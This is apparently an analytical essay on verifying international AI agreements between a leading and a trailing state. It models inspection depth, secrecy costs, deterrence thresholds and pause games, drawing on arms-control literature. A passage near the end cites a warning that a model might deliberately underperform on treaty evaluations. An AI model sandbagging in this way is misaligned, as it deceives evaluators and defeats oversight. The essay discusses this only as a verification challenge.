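Suppose inspections are perfect. If the inspected state cheats, its rival knows at once and can respond as it would have without a deal, so the deal has not weakened the rival militarily. Both states also avoid the costs of arming and conflict for as long as the deal lasts, and these savings can be used to reward compliance. On this view, inspections can always overcome the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing, so that difficulty prevents arms control only when the inspections themselves are dangerous.

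The result depends on periods being short, so that a single attempt at arming uses few resources and is unlikely to succeed. In the example, the chance of success is not especially small, at 20 percent per period. Suppose conflict would leave the states with 6 and 3, destroying only 1 unit. Even with perfect detection and no leaks, the left side of the transparency requirement would be 0.90 and the right side 0.98. No deal is possible, because the inspected state has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before anyone can react.

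Halving the length of each period also roughly halves the cost of each attempt and its chance of success, which makes a deal possible again. Perfect detection therefore helps only if it comes early enough, which in an AI agreement means within the response window.

### How far the assumptions can bend

The model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of them would leave the results qualitatively unchanged, although a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. But in the example, with a full-openness shift of 1, the range of workable detection probabilities narrows from 0.49–0.91 to 0.58–0.73 if a compliant state has a 1 percent chance of causing an alarm in each period and every alarm ends the deal in conflict. At 2 percent, no detection probability works. In practice, states would presumably investigate an alarm before ending an agreement over it, but the investigation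 may require deeper access than the original inspection did, and so reveal more.

Monitoring is also free in the model. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that inspectors' budgets are usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. In the example with a detection probability of 0.7, though, the deal has only 0.21 units to spare over the whole future, and inspections that cost more than about 2 percent of each period's stakes would use that up. By contrast, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint, a country's gain from cooperation limits what it will pay for verification.

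In the basic model only one side can arm, but in their appendix Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect each other. Each state can then betray the deal by exploiting the other's openness, refusing inspection, or cheating in secret while staying open. The states can reach a deal only if the total they divide is large enough to give each at least as much as it would get from its best betrayal. When one state opens further, it has less to gain from secret cheating, but its rival has more to gain from exploiting that openness.

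Reciprocity therefore doesn't cancel out the danger, because a state tempted to exploit its rival can shut out inspectors first and then fight at an advantage. A deal exists if and only if the trade-off between transparency and security is mild enough for both states.

In the model, both states also know all the numbers, including how much an inspection would help the inspecting state in a conflict. Real governments have to guess them, and one that underestimates its rival's fear of exposure will mistake a refusal to allow inspections for a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think the United States made this mistake with Iraq.

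The model also assumes that when the inspected state expels the inspectors, its prospects in a conflict return to what they were before it admitted them. This assumption matters more for AI than it did for missiles. It is plausible for mobile launchers, which can be moved after inspectors learn their location, but less so for a training method, which the inspecting state would still know after its inspectors left. Expelling them would not undo that loss, so the inspected state would have to weigh it before letting anyone in.

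In the bargaining model, the information inspectors gain is also valuable only in a conflict, whereas a state that learned a rival's AI training methods could use them immediately in its own laboratories, perhaps without violating the agreement. In principle, the inspected state could be compensated with a larger share of the disputed stakes, but it is hard to imagine two governments agreeing on how much larger.

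Coe and Vaynman assume that disclosure never benefits the inspected state, because a state would already have published anything it would gain from revealing. That seems right when outsiders can verify a show of strength without inspectors. It is less convincing for AI, where a state might want its rival to know how capable its models are but be unable to show this credibly without granting access.

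### Which technologies make the trade-off severe

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that help explain why some technologies are easier to control than others, even though nearly all have both military and civilian uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

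Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest. Inspecting a widely used technology in one place may reveal weaknesses in other weapons that rely on it or in whatever is nearby, and in civilian industry it may reveal trade secrets. Nuclear weapons and reactors are powerful but isolated, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

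The outcome in the bargaining example depends largely on how much conflict value an inspection shifts per unit of detection probability. High integration increases the shift, and low distinguishability reduces the detection probability. Doubling the shift from 1 to 2 rules out a deal, and so does halving the detection probability under full access.

The example also suggests why states sometimes accept very intrusive inspections. Suppose full access to an isolated technology detects only 60 percent of violations but shifts only half a unit of conflict value. A deal is then possible, but only if inspectors get at least 80 percent of full access. Vaynman and Volpe expect this pattern for technologies that are hard to distinguish but not widely integrated, and cite inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

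They test their theory on 24 military technologies, which give 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only two cases combined high distinguishability with low integration, and the superpowers reached agreements on both. Five cases fell into what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

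The pattern supports the theory, but each group has too few cases to rule out other explanations, and Vaynman and Volpe had to use judgement to classify many of the technologies. Explanations differ even for the successes. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s partly to military missiles having come to look different from space rockets, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites.

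Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and they expect the technology to be so widespread that states will fear what an inspection would reveal. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

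This forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which would probably exclude much of AI. They say most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. Rivals who feared a decisive AI breakthrough might gain a great deal from limiting AI.

The classification also depends on what an agreement limits. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the large computing clusters used to train frontier models between missile silos and biotechnology. They are easier to monitor because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply of chips. But the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A limit on such clusters might need less intrusive inspections than a limit on what models can do, though it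 would provide less information about the models themselves.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a new monitoring tool helps arms control if a state can use it from outside its rival's territory, because the state would gather that information with or without an agreement. A tool that needs the rival's consent helps if both states can verify that it collects only what they agreed on, but the inspecting state may have to reveal how the tool works to prove this. Technology that helps a state hide its activities hinders arms control because inspectors then need deeper access to detect the same violation.

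A tool that detects more violations can therefore undo a deal. Suppose that inspectors in the example detect 60 percent of violations and their visits shift 0.6 units of conflict value, which meets both requirements. A new method of analysis then raises detection to 80 percent, but it also extracts more military information from the same visits and increases the shift to 1. The security requirement allows a shift of at most about 0.91, so the inspected state should now refuse inspections it previously accepted.

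Daley thinks AI itself will create this problem. An AI system that searches data-centre records for forbidden training runs could also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival's future systems could extract from stored records. If it hands over less data, its rival becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access.

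## Predicted access depths for a leading and a trailing state

No published model appears to work out how deeply two rival states would let each other examine their AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* comes close, but it assumes the same intensity of monitoring for both countries and leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes. The small model below combines the deterrence threshold with the secrecy cost, using only invented numbers for illustration.

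A leading and a trailing state agree on a ceiling for what their models can do. The treaty schedules one examination of each state's models and fixes the depth of each in advance. A depth is feasible for an inspected state if the detection probability at that depth reaches the state's deterrence threshold and the state loses less from exposing secrets than it gains from the agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets much the same two conditions for verifying AI treaties.

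In this model, unlike the bargaining model, leaked secrets are a loss even if both sides keep the agreement. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic: the inspecting state is not tempted to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned, and satellites, spies and chip inspections catch undeclared AI models at least as often as examiners catch forbidden abilities in declared ones.

### The base case

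| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Secrecy cost to the leading state | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Secrecy cost to the trailing state | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each state gains 5 from the agreement, before subtracting its secrecy cost. The deterrence threshold is 0.4 for the leading state and 0.8 for the trailing state. Under the threshold formula, this means the leading state's gain from undetected cheating is two-thirds of its loss from being caught, while the trailing state's gain is four times its loss.

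Black-box access to the leading state's models catches too few violations to deter that state from cheating. White-box access would deter it, but the state would lose 12 by granting it, more than double what it gains from the agreement. Grey-box access detects violations with probability 0.6, which is enough to deter cheating, and the state loses 4 by granting it, which is less than it gains. Only white-box access deters the trailing state, which loses 3 by granting it, also less than it gains. The leading state therefore concedes grey-box access, for a net gain of 1, and the trailing state concedes white-box access, for a net gain of 2.

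This is the only one of the nine possible combinations of depths that works. If both states grant grey-box access, the trailing state cheats. If both grant white-box access, the leading state would rather have no agreement. If both grant black-box access, each state cheats.

The leading state's secrecy cost rises so steeply because a rival could learn more from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrates how a leading state might view this risk. It proposes that the United States lead a partnership of companies and allied governments to develop advanced models, and it excludes adversaries because the risk of espionage and theft would be "unacceptably high". It accepts that the partnership could become a primary site for arms control inspections, but only with very high information security.

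### Making unequal terms look more equal

A government may struggle to defend a treaty that lets its rival's inspectors see more than its own do. The treaty could instead set the same depth for both states and vary the number of examinations. Suppose inspectors examine the leading state once and the trailing state twice, always at grey-box depth. If the two examinations of the trailing state succeed or fail independently, inspectors catch a violation there 84 percent of the time, which is enough. That state loses at most 3 from the two examinations combined, the same as from a single white-box examination.

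The weakness is the assumption that the two examinations are independent. If engineers have trained a model to hide an ability from grey-box tests, the second examination will probably miss it for the same reason as the first. The second team would have to catch at least half of the violations that the first team missed. Different tests or different examiners might catch that many, but repeating the same tests wouldn't.

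Another option is to choose the depth of access by lottery. The leading state could always grant black-box access and add grey-box access one time in three, without knowing beforehand which time it will be. That gives a detection probability of 0.4 and cuts its expected loss of secrecy from 4 to 2. The benefit shrinks over time, because after three rounds there is a 70 percent chance that the rival has had grey-box access at least once, and it keeps what it learned. The same lottery also can't work for both states. A lottery that deters the trailing state would include white-box access two times in three, which would raise the leading state's expected loss of secrecy to more than 9.

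### When the leading state is harder to deter

The leading state's threshold might rise from 0.4 to 0.7 if its government came to believe that one more secret advance would settle the rivalry. With everything else unchanged, grey-box access, which has a detection probability of 0.6, would no longer deter it, and it would still lose 12 by granting white-box access. No deal would then exist, even though each state would gain 5 if both complied and neither had to prove it. Drawing lots wouldn't help either, since the leading state would lose 6.7 on average to reach 0.7.

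A sealed environment, in which agreed tests run on a model while neither side can copy the other's secrets, could save the agreement. Suppose it cuts what the leading state loses under white-box access from 12 to 4 and leaves the detection probability at 0.9. Both states then gain from white-box access, by the same net amounts as in the base case. This also removes the awkwardness of unequal terms.

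The leading state's deterrence threshold is 0.7, so it would still be deterred if the trailing state's inspectors had a detection probability of 0.75 inside the sealed environment instead of 0.9. The same fall would leave the trailing state undeterred, but its secrets are worth little enough that inspectors could examine its models outside the sealed environment.

Baker argues that if researchers develop private and secure methods of inspecting AI chips, the remaining secrecy concerns will be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Some states would still worry about having inspectors or their equipment physically close to sensitive information, but nuclear states accepted that too. His argument concerns rules on training that inspectors can check through the chips. Examining a finished model for a forbidden ability is a different task and would probably reveal more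 sensitive information.

### When the trailing state's examiners are less skilled

The base case assumes that both states' examiners are equally good. That seems unlikely, because finding a hidden ability takes much of the same expertise as building a capable model. Suppose the trailing state's examiners detect violations with probabilities of only 0.2, 0.35 and 0.7 at the three depths. The base deal then fails, because detection with grey-box access to the leading state's models falls just short of the 0.4 needed, and the leading state still loses too much from white-box access to concede it.

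The rival needs deeper access because its examiners find less with the access they have, not because the leading state is skilled at hiding things. A leading state that wanted the agreement would therefore have an incentive to teach its rival's examiners how to catch it. Raising their grey-box detection from 0.35 to 0.4 would be enough. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects between the United States and China could help, although the trailing state might suspect the leading state of withholding its best methods.

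The leading state's own researchers could also run the tests while foreign inspectors watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this as an improvement on trusting a developer's own reports. It provides the missing expertise, but the researchers work for the state under suspicion and may not try very hard. The inspectors also need to be sure that they are watching a test of the right model, and the paper notes that it is difficult to give them enough access for that without creating security risks.

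A third party could supply examiners instead. Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor that sees whatever it needs to but reports only whether a state complies, which in principle would also remove the secrecy problem. But both states would have to trust the monitor. The trailing state might fear that it would suppress evidence of cheating. The leading state might fear that its rival had planted spies in it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

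Better examiners on the leading side have the opposite effect. If they could catch 80 percent of violations with grey-box access, the trailing state would no longer have to concede white-box access. Grey-box access for both states would then work, provided the trailing state's examiners had their base-case skill.

### When compensation helps

The leading state loses 12 by granting white-box access. Suppose the trailing state gains 8 from what its examiners learn. If both states grant white-box access and neither pays the other, the leading state gains 5 from the agreement and loses the 12, so it is 7 worse off than without an agreement. The trailing state gains 5 from the agreement plus that 8, and loses 3 in secrets of its own, so it is 10 better off. Any payment between 7 and 10 from the trailing state to the leading state leaves both better off. A payment of 8.5 would split the benefit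 evenly, at 1.5 each.

Payment works here because the two states together gain more than they lose. If the trailing state could use less than 5 of the 12 that the leading state loses, no payment would satisfy both. The rest of the loss benefits neither state, and a government might well lose more from the end of its lead than a rival gains from catching up.

Even a successful payment is second-best, because the two states would share a benefit of 3, and they share at least that much in the base deal without a payment. Compensation is therefore most useful when grey-box access to the leading state isn't enough, for example when its threshold is 0.7.

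In that situation, a smaller payment can work if the leading state receives it only for complying. Suppose its threshold of 0.7 reflects a gain of 7 from undetected cheating and a loss of 3 if caught. The trailing state deposits 1.8 with a neutral country, which gives the money to the leading state at the end of the agreement unless inspectors have caught it cheating. The leading state now loses 4.8 if caught, so its threshold falls to 7/11.8, or about 0.59. Grey-box access is enough again, and both states benefit, although the trailing state only barely does. If the stakes were ten times as large, the same deposit would barely lower the threshold.

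Governments would find any such payment hard to arrange. The leading state would want the money before it opened its models, because a rival that already had the secrets could stop paying, while the trailing state would want access first. They could proceed in stages, with a payment for each examination, but a single examination may reveal the most valuable secret.

### Why payment cannot cure a temptation to exploit

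The analysis so far assumes that the inspecting state is never tempted to exploit what it learns. But a white-box examination might let the trailing state disable its rival's military AI systems, in an attack that would be worth 11 to it. The secrets have leaked by then, so neither state can recover their value by staying in the agreement or leaving it. The agreement still offers 5 to each state, or 10 in total. Even if the leading state handed over its entire share, the trailing state would do better by attacking.

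A payment the trailing state has already made for access doesn't change this, because the money is gone whether it attacks or not. If the attack were worth only 7, the leading state could prevent it by giving up 2 of its own 5. But the trailing state would be tempted to attack for as long as the knowledge stayed useful, so the leading state would have to keep paying and could expect the price to rise.

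The bargaining model already allows for such payments. Coe and Vaynman note that their results depend on whether a surplus exists, not on how the states divide it, so no payment can make a deal work if it fails the security requirement. The remedy has to reduce what the inspecting state learns or what it could do with that knowledge. For instance, the leading state might fix a weakness before inspectors arrive.

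### Which rival is more tempted to cheat

In the base case, a deal exists only because the leading state, which has the more valuable secrets, also has the lower threshold and so is easier to deter. If the thresholds were swapped, the leading state would have to concede white-box access at a cost of 12, and no deal would exist.

*Agreements Have a Clock* supports this assumption. In its main example, each country expects to win half of the control over advanced AI if the two race, and a 32 percent chance of timely detection deters either from cheating. When the leading country expects more than half, an agreement that preserves the existing balance gives the trailing country less to protect, while a successful secret advance would bring it full control. The trailing country is therefore more tempted to cheat. If the split is 60 to 40, the paper's payoffs imply that the required detection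 probability falls to 17 percent for the leading country and rises to 43 percent for the trailing one.

Inspections could add to the trailing state's temptation to run a secret program, because its examiners might learn things from the leading state's models that would speed that program up.

There is also a good case that the leading state is more tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that the more proficient a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely inspectors must watch it, because its covert effort is more likely to succeed quickly. The leading AI state has the experienced researchers and the computing power, and its best permitted model may be only one training run away from the ceiling. If inspectors catch it and the agreement collapses, the race resumes with that state ahead. The trailing state would have to close the gap before its cheating gave it any lead.

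Much of this disagreement is about how an agreement affects the lead. The figures of 17 and 43 percent assume that compliance preserves a 60 to 40 split. If the agreement instead lets the trailing country draw level, each country can expect half when both comply, while a race would still favour the leading country 60 to 40. The same payoffs then require a detection probability of 36 percent for the leading country and 29 percent for the trailing one, so the leading country now has the higher requirement.

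Deep inspections of the leading state could cause this kind of levelling. If the leading state expects each further year of inspections to reduce its lead, it has less reason to preserve the agreement, though past leaks don't affect its decision whether to cheat. Its threshold would then rise with the depth of access, and the base case, which treats the threshold as fixed, would be too optimistic. The trailing state seems more likely to cheat under a short agreement that freezes the gap, and the leading state under a long one that gradually closes it.

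Neither state would be tempted to cheat if *The Manhattan Trap* is right about superintelligence. It argues that a race would risk a great-power war, loss of control over the technology, and a dangerous concentration of power even in the winning country. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected the other to. It would gain nothing by cheating on a rival that complies, so its threshold would be zero, and inspections would serve only to reassure each side that the other is complying. This depends on both governments sharing that assessment of the danger, and a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control might not.

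### Which predictions survive a change of numbers

A few results hold whatever numbers go into the model. Allowing unequal depths never rules out an agreement that would be possible with equal depths, because the states can still choose equal ones. As long as deeper access reveals more, each state will want to concede the shallowest depth that deters it from violating the treaty. Less skilled examiners never need less access than more skilled ones. A technique that protects secrets without reducing detection never makes an agreement harder to reach.

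The prediction that the trailing state concedes more is weaker, because it depends on that state being both harder to deter and less worried about its secrets. The prediction that any agreement exists is weaker still. The limits below apply when only one number in the base case changes.

| Number | Base case | The base deal works if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state's threshold | 0.4 | at most 0.6 |
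| Trailing state's threshold | 0.8 | at most 0.9 |
| Leading state's gain from the agreement | 5 | more than 4 |
| Trailing state's gain from the agreement | 5 | more than 3 |
| Leading state's secrecy cost at grey-box | 4 | less than 5 |
| Trailing state's secrecy cost at white-box | 3 | less than 5 |
| Detection by the trailing state's examiners at grey-box | 0.6 | at least 0.4 |
| Detection by the leading state's examiners at white-box | 0.9 | at least 0.8 |

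Some of these margins are thin. The leading state would reject the agreement if grey-box access harmed it a quarter more than expected, and nobody can estimate the value of a training method that precisely. If the gain from the agreement were half as large for both states, neither would accept the access that the other needs. The leading state would accept white-box access only if the gain rose from 5 to above 12, though a government that took the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* seriously might put the gain far higher.

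The trailing state's low secrecy cost is also doubtful, because a state can know less about AI than its rival and still have much to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and whose military owns the inspected sites, because inspectors may also learn about other weapons, corruption or dissent. If the trailing state is the more closed of the two, its white-box cost could easily exceed 5. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage because the Soviet Union could learn so much without inspections. It therefore favoured cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted.

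Detection may get worse as models improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says evaluators should show that their tests would be reliable even if a developer, or the model itself, deliberately underperformed, and it warns that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. In the base case, if white-box detection fell from 0.9 to 0.75, no depth of access would deter the trailing state.

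The states could also choose a rule that is less tempting to break. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival when a state is already known to have a hundred. If cheating on an AI rule brought only a small advantage, the threshold might be below 0.3 for both states. Black-box access would then be enough in both directions. The leading state would lose 1 and the trailing state 0.5, so the agreement would be worth having even if each gained only 2 from it.

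Such a rule would exempt the most dangerous models, but it could lead to stricter rules. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

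## Published models of agreements between AI rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries decide how much monitoring to buy, but not how deeply inspectors may look into an AI model. The paper was written to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

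### A pause that both countries pay to monitor

In the paper's main example, both countries stop improving their models for 36 months but continue their safety research. The game has four steps:

1. The leading country proposes a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one country were cheating.
2. The trailing country accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
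3. If it accepts, each country pays 27m. Both then choose, at the same time, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If only one advances and inspectors discover this within the response window, the other can restart its own program, and both get what they would have got from a race. If inspectors are too late, the cheater keeps its advantage.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at an additional 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause or both develop AI. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

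| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances while its rival pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it isn't caught and loses 1.5 if it is. By the classical formula, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

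The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when m is 0.383/w. The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. Each country loses 0.86 from inspections at this rate and keeps 1.64, which is still better than racing.

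Neither country will agree to lose more from monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter both than it gains from cooperating. Even then, both may race if each expects the other to.

At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would accept gives a 49 percent chance of detecting a violation. Catching three in four violations would take more than twice as much monitoring. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating and takes relatively little monitoring, but it is not very reassuring, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

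### Why the agreement runs out

The trailing country starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first, but slows as the trailing country approaches a rival that has stopped. If it cheated on the first day, it would therefore need 12 months to catch up, and the paper uses this time as the response window.

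The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Computing power doubles every six months, which in this model doubles research capacity every year, so a secret program that starts later needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
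| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Once the window is shorter than 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If a country needs two months to restart its program after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A verified commitment to do equal safety research extends it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

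This means that a fixed inspection timetable becomes less adequate as the pause goes on. If a violation begins at the start of the pause, discovering it ten months later is soon enough, but that delay is too long for a violation that begins a year in.

All of these dates depend on chosen inputs. The paper says no evidence guides the values it gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also illustrative. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. But in the paper's own simulation, a trailing country that cheats from the first day overtakes its paused rival, and the rival then restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so the cheater would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before then.

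### How close the rivals are

The six-month lag comes from the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of American and Chinese models. The project proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year for a future in which AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

Comparing the two countries' models on the same tests could give an estimate of today's lag. But it wouldn't show how much of the trailing state's progress depends on the leading state's, and in this model that matters a great deal. The paper keeps the lag at six months and varies the source of the progress:

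| Trailing country's progress at the start | Response window at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61 percent from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| All from its own research | 6.0 | no agreement |
| All from its own research, with equal computing power | 4.4 | no agreement |

A trailing country with as much computing power as its rival needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the trailing country in the main example. At the standard cost, neither country would pay for that much, but at half the cost an agreement could at least begin.

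If the trailing country relies entirely on its own research, it has to be further behind for an agreement to start. The minimum lag is 11.6 months if the two countries have equal computing power, 7.3 months if the trailing one has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Limits on the trailing country's chips would therefore make an agreement easier to monitor, though presumably harder to negotiate.

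When the countries have equal capability and computing power, the outcome depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement can start if six months of progress is enough, but an agreement can last until month 12.4 if it takes twelve months of progress.

### Adding a secrecy cost

The paper's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. The following calculations add a secrecy cost to the paper's main example. They are illustrations, not the paper's results.

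If the secrets exposed by each unit of monitoring are worth as much as the resources it uses, the cost per unit doubles from 27 to 54, and no agreement can begin. The highest workable cost is 47, so exposed secrets can add at most 20 per unit. At the intensity needed on the first day, that maximum comes to 0.64, about a quarter of what cooperation is worth before monitoring.

A single country with a high secrecy cost can prevent an agreement, because the monitoring intensity is the same for both countries and either can refuse. The secrecy cost also may not rise with the amount of monitoring. If a country bears a fixed secrecy cost of 0.3 for granting any access, the agreement ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

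Leaked methods could also shorten the response window by speeding up the trailing state's own research. Doubling the speed of that research would have the same effect as a year's growth in computing power, and the agreement would end 12 months earlier, at month 6.9. A 20 percent increase would end it about three months earlier. The leading state would lose its secrets and also need more monitoring to be safe from its rival.

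Deeper access may still be worthwhile if it makes violations much easier to find. If it halves the resource cost of monitoring but leaks enough information to double the speed of the trailing state's research, the agreement lasts until about month 24, longer than in the original example. But if the leading state also values the exposed secrets at 13.5 per unit, its total cost returns to 27 and the agreement ends at month 6.9.

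### What inspections reveal about a rival's strength

Even a test that exposes no methods can affect an agreement by revealing how capable a rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study a related problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, they solve for how much safety countries choose given different information about national capabilities, and ask how uncertainty and the decisiveness of a race affect risk. Their model concerns safety choices in a race, whereas inspections would change what each side knows during an agreement.

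The pause game gives some idea of how much that could matter. Suppose both countries expect a race to give each of them half the control over advanced AI, and then a test shows that the leading country would win 55 percent. That makes the trailing country harder to deter, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it lasts until month 2.9. If the test instead shows that the leading country would win 45 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

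Black-box access is enough to cause these changes. If the leading state is further ahead than its rival thinks, it therefore has a reason to refuse even shallow tests, though it may be complying and want the agreement to last.

### Whether cheating would pay at all

The pause game assumes that each state would like to advance alone. *The Manhattan Trap* disputes this for superintelligence and calls the race a trust dilemma, in which a state would race only if it expected its rival to. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

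The decision then depends on how confident a state is that its rival is holding back. If it puts that probability at p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

An inspection can provide some of that confidence. Suppose the state needs 50 percent confidence but begins at 30 percent. If inspectors detect 60 percent of violations, as in the illustrative grey-box case, a clean result raises its confidence to 52 percent. If they detect 30 percent, as in the black-box case, a clean result raises its confidence to only 38 percent.

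*The Manhattan Trap* calls for little examination of models. It relies mainly on satellites, which can already see data centres as large as a superintelligence project would need, without any new disclosure. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips would supplement this. It also suggests keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI, so that inspectors see less. It concedes that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. For AI in general, it shares Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism.

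Much of the difference between its conclusions and the pause game's depends on how dangerous it would be for one country to advance alone. With the pause game's payoffs, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe makes a secret advance worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. Above 34 percent, a secret advance would be worth less than complying.

Deterrence can also fail because racing is too dangerous. Suppose a lone advance still carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, but a race between two countries carries more than 53 percent. A country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join a race. Its rival knows this, so no amount of inspection deters the rival from cheating. When *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the risks from its own simulations, where racing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the threat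 to restart development isn't credible because safety research hasn't yet made a race survivable enough.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler model to study agreements enforced through AI chips. Each chip would carry a special processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. Compliance is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If P is the probability of catastrophe in a race and W is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, a state does better by complying than by cheating as long as U × (1 − P) × W is less than 1.

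With U = 1.5 and P = 0.1, a cheater would need at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance closer to one half. If P is greater than 1 − 1/U, which is a third in this example, cheating never pays. (The paper prints this condition as 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

The same formula shows whether a leading state would join. Aarne and Petrie think that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. But with U = 1.5 and P = 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to that state, so it would not join. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 percent, or if the trailing state offered enough concessions.

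An agreement would be less attractive to a state if inspections exposed its secrets. A leading state with a 70 percent chance of winning a race would value the race at 0.945, so it would accept an agreement worth 1. If inspections exposed secrets worth a tenth of the agreement's value, the agreement would be worth only 0.9 and the state would refuse.

Access is not a choice in this model either, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could temporarily allow more intrusive inspections to regain trust. Two states could write something similar into a treaty from the start, allowing shallow access by default and deeper access after a finding that the inspected state can't explain. An honest state would expose its most valuable secrets only if something went wrong, though false alarms would harm it more.

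### Whether openness can prove good intentions

A rival may accept that a state is complying today and still fear what that state will do once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival. Unconvinced adversaries might start a war to prevent it from gaining that advantage.

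In their games, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States first sends a costly signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Can it reassure the rival? |
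|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
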